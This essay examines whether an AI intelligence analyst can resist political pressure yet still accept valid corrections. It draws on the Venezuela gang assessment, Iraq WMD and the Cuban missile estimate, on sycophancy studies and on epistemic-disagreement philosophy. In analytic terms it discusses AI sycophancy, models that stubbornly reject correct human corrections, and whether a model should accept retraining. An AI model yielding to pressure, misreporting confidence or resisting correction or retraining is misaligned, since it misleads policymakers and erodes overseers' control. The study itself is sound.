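# The Risk That an Independent AI Intelligence Analyst Holds On to Its Own or Its Developer's Errors

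## What an AI intelligence analyst is and why people want it to be independent

Intelligence analysts work out, for people in government, what is happening abroad and what is likely to happen next. They compare material that others collect, such as agents' reports, intercepted messages and satellite photographs, with what their service already knows, and write an assessment for someone with the power to act on it. *AI and Expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst who writes under the pen name William Martin, describes this as delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another country's deliberations, and military planners cannot watch an enemy's missiles firsthand, so they delegate both the observing and the interpreting to an intelligence service. Those who delegate are the analyst's principals, the people or offices that the analyst serves and that may direct the work, such as a minister,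 a president or an agency head.

Most of an intelligence analyst's work is weighing secret information, which rarely amounts to proof. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, divides this work into detecting patterns, forming hypotheses, deciding between competing interpretations, assessing confidence, airing dissent and building consensus. In doing so, analysts follow working rules they call tradecraft. For example, an assessment should state its assumptions, its sources and how confident its writers are.

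Some of those rules govern the boundary between analysts and the people they serve. In the essay *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026), a former CIA analyst who once briefed the vice president, borrows the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal's image of this boundary as a semipermeable membrane through which questions and information may pass freely. Politicization, which means bending an assessment or its use to serve a policy or political aim, breaches that boundary. Both analysts and leaders can be guilty of it. Leaders may order a conclusion changed, though Curlee thinks this is perhaps the rarest form. They can also hint at the answer they want through the questions they choose and the people they admit to meetings, publicise only the reports that suit them, or punish analysts for earlier findings.

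### A dispute over a Venezuelan gang

A case from 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell politicization from ordinary management. In January, Stephen Miller, a senior White House adviser, asked for an assessment of whether Venezuela's government was directing the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the US intelligence agencies, answered in February that the government probably was not. In March, President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act to deport alleged members of the gang. That 1798 law allows the removal of citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it, so the legal case for the deportations was much stronger if Venezuela was directing the gang.

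*What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes what followed. On March 24 Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, told the head of the council to "rethink" the assessment. On April 3, according to leaked emails, Kent wrote that it needed rewriting so that nobody could use it against the director or the president. The council's second memo, dated April 7, kept the main judgment and added some nuance. In May Gabbard dismissed the council's acting head, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump's Venezuela-gang claims* (2025) reported that a member of her staff said they had to go "because they politicized intelligence".

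CSIS offers two readings of Kent's request. Gabbard's office may have been pressing for an answer that suited the policy, or it may have wanted an update because more than a month had passed and officials had since interviewed detained migrants about the gang. The FBI found those interviews credible and dissented in part, judging that some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members to migrate. The other agencies knew of the interviews but discounted them because the migrants had an incentive to make incriminating claims. Gabbard's office called the press account of the emails "false and fabricated". If the April email is genuine, it counts heavily against the second reading, because Kent gave a political reason in it. But requests to revisit an old judgment are a normal part of the work, as CSIS points out, and new interviews are a good reason to make one.

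### The official standards

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the 18 US intelligence agencies, set rules for such situations in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive requires every analytic product to meet five standards, two of which matter most here.

The first is objectivity. Analysts must be aware of their own assumptions, use methods that expose and reduce bias, and consider contrary information. Earlier judgments should not unduly constrain them "when new developments indicate a modification is necessary". The second is independence of political consideration. Nobody may shape an assessment for a particular audience, agenda or policy viewpoint, or let a policy preference influence the judgment.

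More detailed tradecraft rules put these into practice. Analysts express likelihood in fixed terms: "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 per cent. Where appropriate, they name the signs that would change their judgment, and when a major judgment changes, they explain what new information or reasoning changed it.

People who agree on the standards can still disagree about who has broken them. In February 2026 the CIA withdrew or revised 19 older reports, including some on white extremism and contraceptive shortages. Its director, John Ratcliffe, said in the CIA's announcement that the reports fell short of the agency's standards of impartiality. Curlee, appealing to the same directive as Ratcliffe, regards the withdrawals as politicization presented as objectivity.

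### How far agencies use AI for analysis

An AI analyst is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that drafts or makes intelligence assessments. By late 2026 US agencies were using such systems for many parts of the job and occasionally for a whole product. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which works with satellite imagery and maps, was an early case. By June 2025 it issued AI-generated products so routinely that it had a standard label telling readers that no human hands had touched them, according to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*. The CIA's OSIRIS tool uses language models to summarise large volumes of publicly available material and lets analysts question it through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*.

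In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), Ellis said that all of the agency's analytic platforms would have AI "co-workers" within two years. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) covers the speech in which he said that these would help to draft key judgments, edit for clarity and check drafts against tradecraft standards, and that officers would manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Ellis added that the tools would not do the analysts' thinking for them. In a June speech, published as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), the CIA's director similarly said that the agency would take "smart risks" with AI and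 correct course as it went, but that only people could decide which path to follow.

These officials are describing their own programmes, so their accounts are better evidence of what they intend than of how well the programmes work. The plan to have AI help draft key judgments still deserves attention, because these are the conclusions at the top of an assessment and sometimes the only part a busy policymaker reads. A person who edits an AI's draft of them starts from the AI's conclusions.

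ODNI has not written a separate standard of analytic bias for such systems. Its AI directive, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, refers back to Directive 203. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of a US Air Force wing raised the open research question of whether anyone can check that a language model complies. They noted that the same input can yield different outputs and that a model may invent its sources, and remarked that nobody would trust a human analyst who behaved this way.

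### How a language model is made

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, which its developer sets in two stages. In the first, called pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in a large body of text, much of it from the web. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make the words that actually came next slightly more probable. With enough repetition, the model learns grammar, facts and ways of arguing, along with the mistakes and slants in the text.

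At this point it can continue almost any document, but it is not yet a dependable assistant. The developer makes it one through post-training. People write examples of good answers. People or other models also compare answers and choose the better one, and further training makes similar answers more likely. Developers also give the model tasks whose results a computer can check, and reward success. Someone has to decide what counts as a good answer, including how much to hedge, which sources to trust, and what to do when a user objects. Those decisions continue to affect how the finished model answers, though its users may never learn of them.

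Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Gabbard left ODNI in June 2026, Bill Pulte served as acting director, and Jay Clayton took over in August. A model whose training data ended in May 2026 would still name Gabbard as ODNI's director in November unless it had a search tool or someone gave it a newer document. Even then, the model would have to give the new document more weight than what it had learned in training.

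Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give a user's stated view more weight than its support warrants. Post-training can produce it by accident, because people who compare answers often favour the ones that agree with them, and a model trained on their choices learns to agree. Suppose an official asks whether Venezuela directs Tren de Aragua and adds that everybody knows it does. The remark is not evidence about Venezuela, but it will make a sycophantic model lean further towards "yes". This closely resembles the hinting that Curlee describes among human analysts, except that an ordinary leading question can sway the model without the official intending it to.

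### The case for resistance and the danger in it

An AI intelligence analyst should have analytic independence, meaning that it should reach its judgment from the evidence, whatever conclusion a principal prefers. The case for building one that resists pressure starts with what pressure does to people. In Baghdad in 2005 a general sat down at Curlee's laptop, deleted data until a graph no longer showed attacks rising, and told Curlee to print it for a call with the president. Curlee printed it. Twenty years later Collins held to an unwelcome judgment and lost his job. An analyst's livelihood depends on a security clearance that the government can revoke almost at will, and colleagues draw conclusions when it does. Shane Harris of The Atlantic, in an account excerpted in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026), reported that markedly more CIA employees were worried about political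 influence on analysis than before Trump's return, though the survey was voluntary and its results are unpublished. In November 2026 Jim Himes, the Democrat due to chair the House intelligence committee, saw evidence that analysts were avoiding controversial topics, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*. Curlee argues that candour should depend on structures rather than individual courage, and although Curlee has human institutions in mind, an AI analyst could be one such structure. It has no career to protect, and testers could put the same question to it in a thousand slanted versions before anyone relied on it. Independence is also needed more in an AI analyst than in a person, because a sycophantic model would tell principals what they wanted to hear in every office that used it.

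An analyst that resists pressure to change its judgments will keep its wrong judgments as well as its right ones, and an AI analyst may be confidently wrong. Language models write fluently whether the evidence is strong, thin or invented, and a model can call a claim "almost certain" without any record of being right 95 times in 100 when it uses the phrase. Unlike a mistake in arithmetic, which is soon found, a mistaken estimate of a foreign leader's intentions may stand for years, and some such estimates are never clearly shown to be right or wrong.

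An AI analyst may also carry biases from its training text or its developer, and researchers have found that models from different countries lean different ways on international questions. Agencies buy much of their AI from private companies. Ellis said the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI, and was looking to several suppliers. That concern was about restrictions on use, but a company's assumptions about the world are harder to notice than its terms of use. An analyst that no minister can sway may still keep its developer's biases. If many agencies relied on one model, they would share its biases, and a dissent like the FBI's in the Venezuelan case might never arise.

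Finally, it may reject a human correction that is right. For example, an official might correctly tell the model that still names Gabbard as director in November 2026 that the director is Clayton. If its developer has trained it to stand firm when senior people insist, it may treat the correction as pressure and repeat the error. Checking a newspaper would settle this case. Kent's request would be much harder to handle, because an instruction to "rethink" can come from someone with a political motive just as new interviews give a good reason to reconsider. Researchers have begun to measure how often models reject good corrections, but mostly with factual quiz questions that have known answers, which intelligence estimates usually lack.

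An AI analyst therefore needs to be correctable as well as independent. It should change a wrong judgment when someone gives it good reason to, and let authorised people repair it. These requirements can conflict, because a principal who wants a convenient answer and a principal who has spotted a real mistake may send the same message. The developer's problem is to build an analyst that refuses the first and listens to the second, even though the analyst itself may be wrong.

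## Independence from pressure and independence from evidence

An analyst could refuse a convenient answer and still accept a real correction if it gave no weight to what a principal wants to be true and full weight to any evidence the principal brings. Independence and correctability therefore do not conflict in principle. But an analyst can be free of pressure and still fail to revise its judgments in light of the evidence, as the American assessments of Iraq before the 2003 war suggest.

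In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies jointly and wrongly estimated that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and had chemical and biological weapons. A presidential commission later concluded that the agencies did not "make or change any analytic judgments in response to political pressure". Media Matters (2006), a liberal watchdog group, quotes that finding and notes that some senior intelligence officials dispute it. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2005), a research institute, notes that deep in its report the commission describes two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" by questioning a key source.

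Even by the commission's account, the analysts failed to follow the evidence. Wald (2006), drawing on a year as a member of the commission, explains in *Analysts and Policymakers* that they assumed Saddam Hussein was secretly rebuilding his arsenal because he had owned such weapons, had used them, and would not give UN inspectors a full account of them. They too easily rejected evidence to the contrary. In effect, they asked for proof that he had no weapons, when the burden of proof should have been on the claim that he had them.

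### Telling the terms apart

Analytic independence depends on what causes a judgment, so the judgment alone doesn't show whether an analyst is independent. An independent analyst may agree with a president a hundred times in a row if the evidence supports the president's view each time. An analyst that always contradicts the president lets the president's preferences decide its answers, just as a flatterer does.

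A stubborn analyst keeps its judgment under pressure, but also when it meets contrary evidence. As long as it meets only pressure, it looks independent. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) warn in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a developer trying to make a language model more discriminating could instead make it merely "stubborn", and it would still appear less sycophantic.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's responses to pressure and to evidence separately. The model first answers a factual question. The testers then send either a pressure message, which disagrees without adding information ("are you sure?"), or an evidence message, such as a reference note. The rate of unsupported yielding is the share of all correct first answers that the model abandons after a pressure message. The rate of rational updating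 is the share of all wrong first answers that it replaces with the correct one after an evidence message. A good analyst would have a low rate of yielding and a high rate of updating, while a stubborn model would have low rates of both.

Humility is harder to measure. *Disagreement and Public Controversy* (Christensen, 2014) opens with John Stuart Mill's complaint that everyone admits to being fallible but few take any precautions against it. An analyst's precautions include stating no more confidence than the evidence supports and naming what would change the judgment. Timidity can be mistaken for humility, but under ODNI's directive on analytic standards, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. An AI analyst that answered every question with "it is uncertain" would give its principals nothing to correct. Apologising and dropping a sound answer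 at the first objection is not humble either, because it doesn't guard against any error.

Correctability differs from obedience, because an obedient analyst changes its report just because someone orders it to. The rule about pressure and evidence covers how an analyst should correct wrong judgments, but correctability also includes repair. Engineers may need to retrain a model that no argument has persuaded, and whether the model should accept retraining is a separate question from how it should weigh what people tell it.

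An error becomes entrenched if it survives after the evidence against it, or the people able to correct it, have appeared. A judgment that is wrong because nobody had the right information is only mistaken. UN inspectors had spent four years failing to find a revived Iraqi nuclear programme, and experts at the US Department of Energy doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were meant for enriching uranium, but the belief that Iraq had revived the programme survived. Stubbornness was not the only reason. According to Wald, Energy officials told the commission that they had gone along with the wider nuclear judgment because their department did not want to contradict it just before a war. Yielding can therefore entrench a mistake too, if the people who yield are the ones who could have corrected it.

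### What an objection is worth

Probability theory makes the difference between pressure and evidence exact. Suppose an AI analyst gives a 20 per cent probability to the claim that a foreign government directs a criminal gang. Those are odds of 1 to 4. When something new arrives, the analyst needs its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the new item would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Then

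new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The table applies this to three invented cases.

| What the analyst receives | Chance of receiving it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assertion from a principal who would make it either way | 60% | 60% | 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| An assertion from a principal who makes it more often when it is true | 60% | 20% | 3 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
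| A document | 60% | 5% | 12 | 3 to 1 | 75% |

A principal's claim about the gang is evidence, even without reasons, if the principal is more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. If the principal would make the claim either way, it is not evidence, however senior or insistent the principal is. The analyst applies the same multiplication in both cases, so it needs no separate rule for resisting pressure.

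Repeating a claim adds no evidence for it. A principal who has made the claim once will make it again at the next meeting whether it is true or false, so the later statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 even if the original had a ratio of 3. An analyst that counted each repetition as new evidence would go from 43 per cent to 69 after the second meeting and 87 after the third, without having learned anything more about the gang. Analysts can make the same mistake with written reports. Much of the case that Iraq had biological weapons rested on more than 100 reports from a single source, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who was making up his claims. The commission told President Bush that his daily briefings had overstated the nuclear case partly through "repetition of questionable data", in a passage quoted by the partisan blog Perrspectives.

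The weakness of this scheme is that the analyst supplies the numbers. An analyst that started at 1 per cent instead of 20 would reach only 11 per cent after receiving the same document, so overconfidence alone can make it almost impossible to correct, even if its arithmetic is perfect. The analyst can also misjudge the ratio. If it treats everything from an official with a stake in the outcome as worthless, it will reject good documents along with bad arguments.

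Current models seem to make roughly the right kind of adjustments. Shapira and colleagues gave two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models multiple-choice questions they could answer correctly, along with a claim that a wrong option was right. The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the stated accuracy of the claim's source rose. They also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, which is harder to justify. Ma and colleagues tested smaller models and found that the content of a reference note persuaded them less when the user presented it as a personal opinion. Some discount is reasonable, because an unattributed opinion is weaker evidence than a reference work. An intelligence analyst would seldom know a source's accuracy as a percentage, so these results are only weak evidence of whether a model would choose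 sensible ratios for itself.

### Judging a change by what was known at the time

If the analyst moves to 75 per cent because of the document and the claim turns out to be false, that alone doesn't show a fault. Even a perfectly calibrated analyst will, on average, be wrong about one in four of the claims it rates at 75 per cent. Shapira and colleagues observe that credible evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported assertion can be true, so they judge a model's change of answer by the support available when the model made it. ODNI similarly asks for the most accurate judgment possible "based on the information available and known information gaps".

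Judging a model only by its results would reward bad habits. A model that drops a sound judgment because a president insists will seem wise whenever the president happens to be right, and a developer who trained it on those cases would teach it to yield again. Ma and colleagues' definitions depend on results, since they count an update as rational only if the final answer is correct. This does little harm in a quiz whose reference notes support the correct answers. For an intelligence estimate, testers would have to assess how well the evidence supports the judgment.

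Results still matter when there are many of them. If several hundred claims that an analyst rated at 75 per cent come true only half the time, its starting odds or its ratios are wrong.

By this standard, the Iraq estimate was already faulty in October 2002, before anyone had searched the country. The evidence for the weapons was very thin, and Wald thinks events might have gone differently if the estimate had said so. Saddam's history made suspicion reasonable, but nobody seriously considered the explanation that now seems correct, that he had given up the weapons and either failed to document their destruction or wanted Iran and Israel to keep fearing them. An analyst who said that Iraq probably had the weapons but that the evidence was thin would have been wrong about Iraq, but would not have done the job badly.

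### When an equal disagrees

Critics often bring no new evidence but read the existing evidence differently. Philosophers have argued for two decades about how much weight to give such disagreement. They concentrate on epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally likely to judge it correctly.

In the standard example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic calculate each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, holds that each should now regard the two answers as about equally likely, and most of his opponents agree. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, generalises this into the equal weight view, under which you should give yourself the same chance of being right as you would have given before discovering the disagreement, setting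 aside your reasoning on the disputed question. If your critic is a peer, that chance is 50 per cent. It is lower if the critic is the better judge, and higher if something, such as hot weather, is impairing the critic's judgement.

Elga's main argument concerns two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. Suppose one of them may reasonably be 70 per cent confident of being right whenever they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, that friend could conclude, without checking a single race, that the other had made about 70 of the mistakes and was a much worse judge. Elga calls this absurd. If an AI analyst scored its critics against its own conclusions, the resulting record would be just as worthless as evidence of their reliability.

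Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view neglects the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports 20 per cent confidence in a claim. One person reads it correctly and arrives at 20 per cent, while a peer misreads it and arrives at 80. The equal weight view requires both to move to 50, as if they had equal reason to move. In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports 30 per cent, but two peers misread it and arrive at 70 and 90. They average their estimates to 80 and may then regard that confidence as reasonable, although it rests on two mistakes. Kelly thinks people should weigh the original evidence together with the opinions about it.

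Christensen replies that moving toward a peer's view is the right response to one piece of evidence, the peer's dissent, and does not excuse misreading the rest. The person who said 80 already had reason to lower that figure before the two met. The person who read the evidence correctly should still move toward the other's view, because a colleague's opinion can check one's reasoning in a way one's own opinion cannot. The dissent happened to be misleading, but "respecting misleading evidence is no rational defect".

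Kelly's example of two overconfident peers shows a risk for any agency that has one AI model check another. Elga accepts that 99 dissenting peers should overwhelm one person's view, but only if they judged the question independently. Two copies of a model, or two models trained on much the same text, may share a misreading, so their agreement is far weaker evidence than agreement between two people who reached their conclusions separately.

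### May an analyst discount critics because they disagree?

The equal weight view rests on a principle that Christensen calls Independence. In deciding how far to trust a critic's opinion on a question, you must set aside the reasoning that led to your own. Otherwise anyone could argue, "This claim is true, the critic denies it, so the critic is wrong and I can ignore the objection." A novice could dismiss every expert in a field that way. The Iraq analysts came close to this reasoning when they discounted contrary information because it did not fit what they already believed.

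The principle allows people to stand firm against some critics. In Christensen's view, someone who has checked the $43 repeatedly with pencil and calculator may keep that answer even if the friend reports checking just as carefully. Two people this careful would almost never disagree, so something odd must have happened, and each can rule out their own joking, drunkenness or inattention more easily than the other's. Likewise, a stranger's disagreement about one claim should lower your confidence in it, but if the stranger disputes two dozen unrelated claims, they probably have poor judgment. That inference requires independent reasons to think that you are not the unreliable one. An AI analyst has weaker reasons of this kind than a person does, because it cannot check for a slant in its training by noticing whether it feels clear-headed, so it should be slower to dismiss a persistent critic.

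Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, argues that the principle is false. In Lord's example, you have moved into a flat where letters still arrive for Adams, the previous tenant. Priscilla, who sorts the mail, believes from the envelopes that Adams lives there. You may dismiss her opinion because you live there and Adams does not, which is also the reason for your own belief. Independence would allow you to say that you have more evidence than Priscilla but forbid you to cite it, which Lord finds bizarre. Lord thinks the principle fails even when limited to critics with the same evidence, since a professor may answer a student who has misread a passage by pointing to the sentence that settles the matter. Lord also doubts a version that applies only to peers. Andrew Moon, in *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016), offers further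 counterexamples but repairs the principle rather than rejecting it.

Christensen, in *Formulating Independence*, admits that the principle is hard to state and answers some of the objections by proposing that people may use facts about their reasoning but may not assume that it was sound. In his example, Alicia is 99 per cent sure of a logical conclusion when she learns that someone has slipped her a drug that makes such conclusions wrong 30 per cent of the time. Her confidence should drop to about 70 per cent. Even if her conclusion does follow from her premises, she cannot use that to argue that the drug didn't affect her reasoning. But if the drug did not affect problems of this type, she could cite that fact.

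The dispute is still open. Weatherson notes that the equal weight view seems to oblige its own supporters to doubt it, since able philosophers reject it. One critic has called the whole approach hopeless, but Justin contests this in *More Hope for Conciliationism*.

An AI analyst can use Christensen's distinction before the outcome is known. If a minister objects, it may say that its past judgments of this kind were right four times in five, or that three unconnected sources agree. It can also present evidence the minister lacks, as you could tell Priscilla who lives in the flat. It may not argue that the minister must be wrong because the assessment is right. Christensen says the weight of a dissenting opinion should depend on how likely it is to be sincere, how well informed the critic is, and how well the critic is likely to have reasoned. These factors also determine a likelihood ratio.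 If an official would say the same thing regardless of the facts, the objection fails on sincerity and the ratio falls to 1.

One part of Elga's theory could make entrenchment worse. Elga argues that the theory doesn't require us to suspend judgment on every controversial subject, because people seldom regard their political opponents as peers. They think those opponents are wrong on many connected questions too, so the theory gives them no reason to give those opponents' views equal weight. But a model that had absorbed a slanted set of connected beliefs from its developer could use the same reasoning to treat only critics who shared its slant as peers.

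### Three hard cases

A minister tells the analyst that its assessment of the gang is wrong, for a reason too secret to share. To the analyst this looks like pressure, because it has been shown no evidence. Elga distinguishes deferring to someone's information from deferring to their judgment, and the minister may have better information without being a better judge of it. If the analyst ignored every such statement, it would be in the position of Priscilla, who reasoned correctly from the envelopes but was wrong about who lived in the flat. If it accepted every one, any minister could get any answer by mentioning a secret. The analyst should give the statement as much weight as the minister's record warrants, perhaps a likelihood ratio of 3. It can then report both figures, 20 per cent on the material it has seen and 43 per cent with the minister's statement included, and ask that someone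 with access examine the secret. The Curveball case shows why that examination matters. The foreign service holding him would not let American officers interview him, yet his reports became the main basis for the finding on biological weapons.

Someone may also ask a good question for a bad reason, as Joe Kent may have done in the Venezuelan case. A bad motive lowers the value of what an official asserts, but if the official's question exposes a gap, the gap was there whoever asked. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) defends close and continuing contact between analysts and policymakers partly because it lets each side raise questions the other has missed. The Iraq commission, as quoted in The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls*, wanted "sharp questioning" of every important assessment. A principal may also demand more certainty when more is at stake. Wald proposes different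 thresholds of certainty for different uses of intelligence, which would change how sure an analyst must be before reporting a finding but would not change the 20 per cent.

A minister's bad motives distort analysis through the choice of which assessments to question. Suppose that questioning an assessment reveals half of its errors. If the minister questions only unwelcome assessments, the analyst will correct half of the errors that run against the policy and none of those that favour it. The analyst could answer each question honestly and still produce a slanted body of work. To avoid this, it would need to ask the same questions about the judgments that the minister likes.

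Forgery is harder still to handle, because it is pressure in the form of evidence. The document in the table had a ratio of 12 because such a document would turn up 60 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 5 per cent if it were false. Suppose a faction that wants the claim believed would forge such a document in a further 15 per cent of the cases in which the claim is false. The ratio drops to 3, and the analyst's confidence should rise only to 43 per cent instead of 75. ODNI tells analysts to consider a source's motives and the possibility of deception, and an analyst that has done so has updated properly even if the forgery fools it. Before the Iraq war, forged papers described an attempt to buy uranium in Africa. The CIA eventually did not believe the story and the October estimate did not rely on it, but Wald still lists the papers among the factors that contributed to the failure.

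AI models may be easier to fool in this way than people are. When Shapira and colleagues had a user report that a lookup tool had returned a certain answer, most models shifted toward that answer nearly as much as when the tool itself returned it. An aide could therefore give an unsupported claim the weight of an official record by describing it as one. To prevent this, an AI analyst would have to fetch the record itself or treat the claim as only the aide's word.

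It would also have to track which judgments rest on which documents, so that it could revise every affected judgment when someone exposes a forgery. The agencies failed to do this with a source whose reports had seemed to confirm Curveball's. They discovered that this source, too, was a fabricator, but inadvertently left the reports in circulation for policymakers to use.

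## What the record of human analysts shows

Analysts and their principals have often disagreed, and in a few well-documented cases later evidence showed who was right. These disputes were over real intelligence, so they are closer to an AI analyst's work than a factual quiz is. But the analysts were people, with reasons for persisting that an AI system may not share. The fullest record concerns Cuba in 1962, when the CIA's analysts followed a careful procedure, reached a wrong judgment, and kept it when the agency's own director objected.

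### The estimate of 19 September 1962

Between mid-July and early September 1962, about 70 ships brought Soviet weapons and building equipment to Cuba, at least three times as many as in the first half of the year. The CIA's Board of National Estimates, led by the historian Sherman Kent, had to explain the shipments. The board's draft became Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62 after the other intelligence agencies had reviewed it.

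In the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), analysts believed that Moscow valued Cuba mainly for political reasons and was arming it to deter an American attempt to overthrow Fidel Castro. They saw that medium-range ballistic missiles on the island would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but they thought a submarine base more likely. They judged either step "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" because Moscow had never accepted so much risk in its dealings with the United States.

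Amy Zegart, in a 2012 essay for the Hoover Institution, lists their other reasons. As far as the analysts knew, the Soviet Union had not placed such weapons even in its satellite countries. They also expected a missile base to need conspicuously more Soviet personnel than the 4,000 or so they believed were in Cuba. There were actually 41,900, so the large presence they expected to accompany missiles was already there, but American intelligence did not learn the true number for another 25 years.

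### John McCone's dissent

John McCone, a conservative Republican businessman, had become director of the CIA the previous year. Although he was an adviser to the president, he was a principal to the analysts. In *Soviet MRBMs in Cuba*, a memorandum he wrote just after the crisis, McCone records that he first raised the possibility of medium-range missiles on 10 August, before anyone had identified the cargoes.

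On 29 August a U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites for anti-aircraft missiles. McCone, who was on his honeymoon in France, cabled his deputy, Marshall Carter, that he found such costly defences hard to explain unless they were meant to hide something, such as ballistic missiles that the Soviets would install once American planes could no longer fly over. He suggested that the board study the motives behind the defences. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on these cables, Carter replied on 11 September that the board still found other explanations more reasonable. On 20 September, after seeing the estimate's conclusions, McCone suggested that a missile base would give the Soviets such a strong bargaining position in other disputes that they might take an unexpected risk to get one.

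McCone asked a better question than the analysts did, but he had little evidence. Holland (2005) points out in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* that the Soviets had already sent the same air-defence missile to other client states. It was therefore likely to turn up in Cuba whether or not there was a nuclear base to protect, so its presence was weak evidence of one, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. McCone's remark that Cuba's defences seemed to exceed those of most Soviet satellites was stronger evidence, but he was wrong about their purpose. The Soviet plan did put the air defences in first, but to protect the ballistic missiles from air attack. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was relying on camouflage to hide the ballistic missiles.

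McCone's colleagues also had reason to discount what he said. In August he had suggested staging a fake provocation against the American base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Castro. His desire for an invasion could have led him to believe there were missiles in Cuba whether or not there were any.

The scholars James Blight and David Welch conclude that McCone's dissent "holds no interesting general lesson for intelligence assessment". That seems right about forecasting, since one good guess does not show anyone how to make the next. Kent thought much the same. In lecture notes from the early 1970s, which Davis published in *Sherman Kent’s Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, Kent wrote that unsupported intuition "doesn't make converts". Even with the president's attention, McCone would have faced the combined intelligence agencies and the government's four leading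 experts on the Soviet Union. Kent asked those four afterwards what they had thought, and all admitted that they had believed the estimate.

### Where the planes did not fly

McCone's dissent did matter for the more practical question of where to look. On 10 September Secretary of State Dean Rusk and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, worried about losing a U-2 over Cuba. They had the month's remaining flight over the island split into four shorter ones, which would either stay offshore or cross small parts of the centre and east. Bad weather delayed these flights until between 26 September and 7 October. Recognisable missile equipment had reached San Cristóbal, in the west, on 17 or 18 September.

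The four flights found no ballistic missiles, and officials cited the photographs to rebut the administration's critics. But the planes had avoided western Cuba, so the photographs were almost no evidence of whether missiles were there. Carter protested against the limits on 19 September, the day the estimate came out, and Holland thinks the estimate made his case harder to win. If Holland is right, the estimate's confident judgment helped to discourage the search that would have corrected it.

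McCone returned to Washington in late September, saw a map of the areas that reconnaissance planes had photographed, and took the matter to a White House committee. Meanwhile, CIA officers had matched an agent's report of secret work near San Cristóbal with two refugees' accounts of large missiles heading west. They asked the Pentagon's intelligence agency to request a reconnaissance flight over the area, because they feared officials would dismiss a CIA request as politicized. President Kennedy approved a single flight over western Cuba. No American plane had photographed the ground along its route for 45 days. On 14 October the pilot took 928 photographs in six minutes, and the next day interpreters found the missiles in them.

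Holland argues that failing to look for the missiles mattered more than failing to predict them. The case for McCone's flights did not depend on his being right about the missiles, because even a modest chance of finding nuclear missiles justified the risk of losing a U-2 over Cuba, which the CIA's specialist put at one in six. An AI analyst that disagreed with a principal could likewise keep its estimate and still recommend the search that would settle the matter.

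### Kent's defence and Smith's critique

Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, admitted that the estimate was wrong but denied that the analysts had worked badly. Observers in Cuba had sent more than a thousand reports in six months. The CIA's inspector general later picked out eight that were possibly related to strategic missiles. Kent thought that at most three of these should have "stopped the clock", and none had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had repeatedly proved observers on the ground wrong, so the analysts relied on precedent. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and the analysts assumed that Moscow knew how fiercely Americans would react to missiles in Cuba. Americans did react fiercely, so in Kent's view Khrushchev had misjudged them. Kent wrote that no method can be expected to divine when an enemy is about to make a dramatic mistake.

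Kent also defended the analysts for not simply reporting the worst that could happen. Policymakers who hear constant alarms either stop listening or become frightened and act foolishly. If analysts should be judged by what they could know at the time, much of this defence holds.

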